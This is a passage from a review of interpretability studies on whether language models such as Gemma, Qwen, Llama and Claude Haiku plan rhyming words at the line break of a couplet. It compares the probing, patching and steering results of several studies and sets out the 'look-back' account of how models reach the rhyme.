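The critical position in Haiku was the line break. Maar and colleagues found that steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Consistent with this, a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line that ends in such a word. It does not respond to the break after the second line, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the line break.

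*Where's the Plan?* examines this difference in models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The researchers first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word and tested them on another 200. In the largest model of each family, the probe did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. The largest gap in accuracy between these two positions grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

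The state at the line break could contain this information just because attention copied it from the previous word, even if no later computation uses it. The researchers tested this with patching. They ran pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", each followed by "and hoped that", then replaced states from the first run with states from the second and counted how often the line ended in a rhyme for "fear". The table gives the results for replacing the states at one position in every layer.

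| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's states | New rhyme after replacing the line break's states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break. The other models relied on the last word for the rhyme, even where a probe could read it at the line break. Replacing a state with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect wasn't caused merely by disturbing the model.

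Patching one layer at a time shows when the information moves. In Gemma-3 27B, patching the last word was very effective in early layers but much less so from around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the line break became effective, peaking at 63% at layer 33. The model probably copies the rhyme to the line break around these layers, so changing the last word after that has little effect. The researchers traced most of the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only the information that passed through those heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

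This experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%. A larger check with steering vectors showed the same difference between Gemma-3 27B and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. But all the patching prompts already contained the opening words of the second line, and the researchers measured only the rhyme. The results therefore show where the model gets its information about the rhyme, but they don't show whether it writes towards a chosen word.

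Gemma-3 27B also doesn't depend on the line break alone. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well by their measures. It failed only when they blocked both. This is compatible with the patching result, because the model can use the last word when the line break is unavailable and still usually follow the line break when it contains the wrong rhyme.

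Small models don't seem to use the line break for rhyming. Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using cross-layer transcoders and an intervention modelled on the Haiku study. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break and let the model write the next line. The new line began with the injected word in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme didn't change to match it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme with "about".

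The features in this experiment may not be comparable to Haiku's. The Anthropic team found theirs by tracing back from a finished rhyme, while Jacopin selected features by the words they promote. Such a feature is likely to make the model write the word immediately, as happened here. His method would also not detect a plan stored in a different form.

Jacopin therefore also replaced the whole state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, without using any features. The replacement came from a poem that was identical except for the last word before the break, which called for a different rhyme. The model switched to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain. The two poems' states at the line break differed, so they held some information about that word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

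Nainani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met their criteria for planning, and the features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote that word.

### How far the results conflict

The studies use the word "planning" for effects at different positions, and they change the model in different ways.

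| Study | Position and intervention | Effect on the rhyme | Words before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku study | Line break; suppressing or injecting features for words | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases | Changed to suit the new word |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word or line break; adding an average difference | Changed in all 23 models at the last word, clearly in two sizes of Gemma at the line break | Favoured the new rhyme without the first line |
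| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line; scaling features for sounds | New rhyme in about 40% of cases in larger models | Changed, but did not make the new rhyme more likely |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Last word or line break; replacing states | Changed at the last word in most models, at the line break only in Gemma-3 27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Line break; injecting features or replacing states | No clear change | First word often changed |

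Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the results are compared at the same position. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with 1 billion parameters based on changes at the last word. Jacopin found no effect at the line break in models of similar size, and Maar and colleagues found no pronounced effect there in small models either. *Where's the Plan?* also found that small models don't rely on the line break and, like Maar and colleagues, identifies Gemma-3 27B as an exception.

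The choice of intervention explains less of the disagreement, because adding a vector and replacing a state gave the same overall result in the three largest models tested in *Where's the Plan?*. The rates still can't be compared between studies, because adding a vector multiplied by 7 and replacing a state completely are interventions of different strengths, and the models differ in how well they rhyme.

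The results still conflict on whether models prepare for the rhyme during the second line, but the measures differ too much to settle the matter. They also differ between Haiku and the open models. Jacopin suggests that planning may appear only above a certain size, since Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than the models in that study. Scale may affect whether a model plans a specific word, but it can't be the only reason a model uses the line break, since Gemma 2 9B uses it and the larger Llama-3 70B doesn't. Architecture or training must also matter, and a model that doesn't use the line break doesn't necessarily plan less.

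### The look-back account

Hanna and Ameisen propose a mechanism that requires little planning. In their account, Qwen-3 begins the second line without preparing the rhyme. A few tokens before the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending become active. These cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending, and copy the rhyme features from there. The copied features then make a rhyming word more likely.

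They tested each part of this mechanism on couplets that the models had originally rhymed. Early in the second line, they strengthened the features for an approaching line ending, and most models then rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed these features, rhyming accuracy fell below 20% in all but the smallest model, though the text remained fluent. Reversing the line-ending features in the first line had a similar effect. Redirecting just five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less.

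The look-back account explains why the last word of the first line matters in nearly every model, since the attention heads get the rhyme from that word. It also explains why a probe can succeed at the line break while patching there fails, and why the wording of Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme.

A model can also attend back to the line break. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to both the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line. The heads usually contribute significantly to the next word only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, transferring their outputs from a steered run into an ordinary one reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. So even when the line break matters, the model may use the information there only late in the second line.

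A model that looks back late could still plan a few words ahead. In some Qwen-3 14B couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in ordinary stories and sometimes got a phrase that led naturally to the feature's word, such as "a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it. Short-range planning could also explain much of the regeneration result, because words near the end of a line have the most influence on what follows. The J-lens experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is also consistent with such planning, since the word that changed from "coming" to "morning" came directly before the rhyme.

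Changes near the start of a line are harder to explain. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from -ee to -ight in one couplet, the most likely word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all". The model's probabilities shifted only slightly at that point and more clearly later. The early shift could be a weak influence of the rhyme or a side effect of the steering vector. Blocking attention to the first line only while the model writes the first half of the second line would help distinguish these explanations. If the early words help prepare the rhyme, the resulting lines should lead up to the rhyme less well.

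The account fits Haiku least well. Haiku may also look back to the line break when it reaches the end of a line, but the line break holds candidate words as well as a sound to match. The model had narrowed the candidates to words such as "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the line. Suppressing "rabbit" also removed "like", three words before the rhyme. If the model had looked up only the required sound, nothing would have led it to set up a comparison with an animal.
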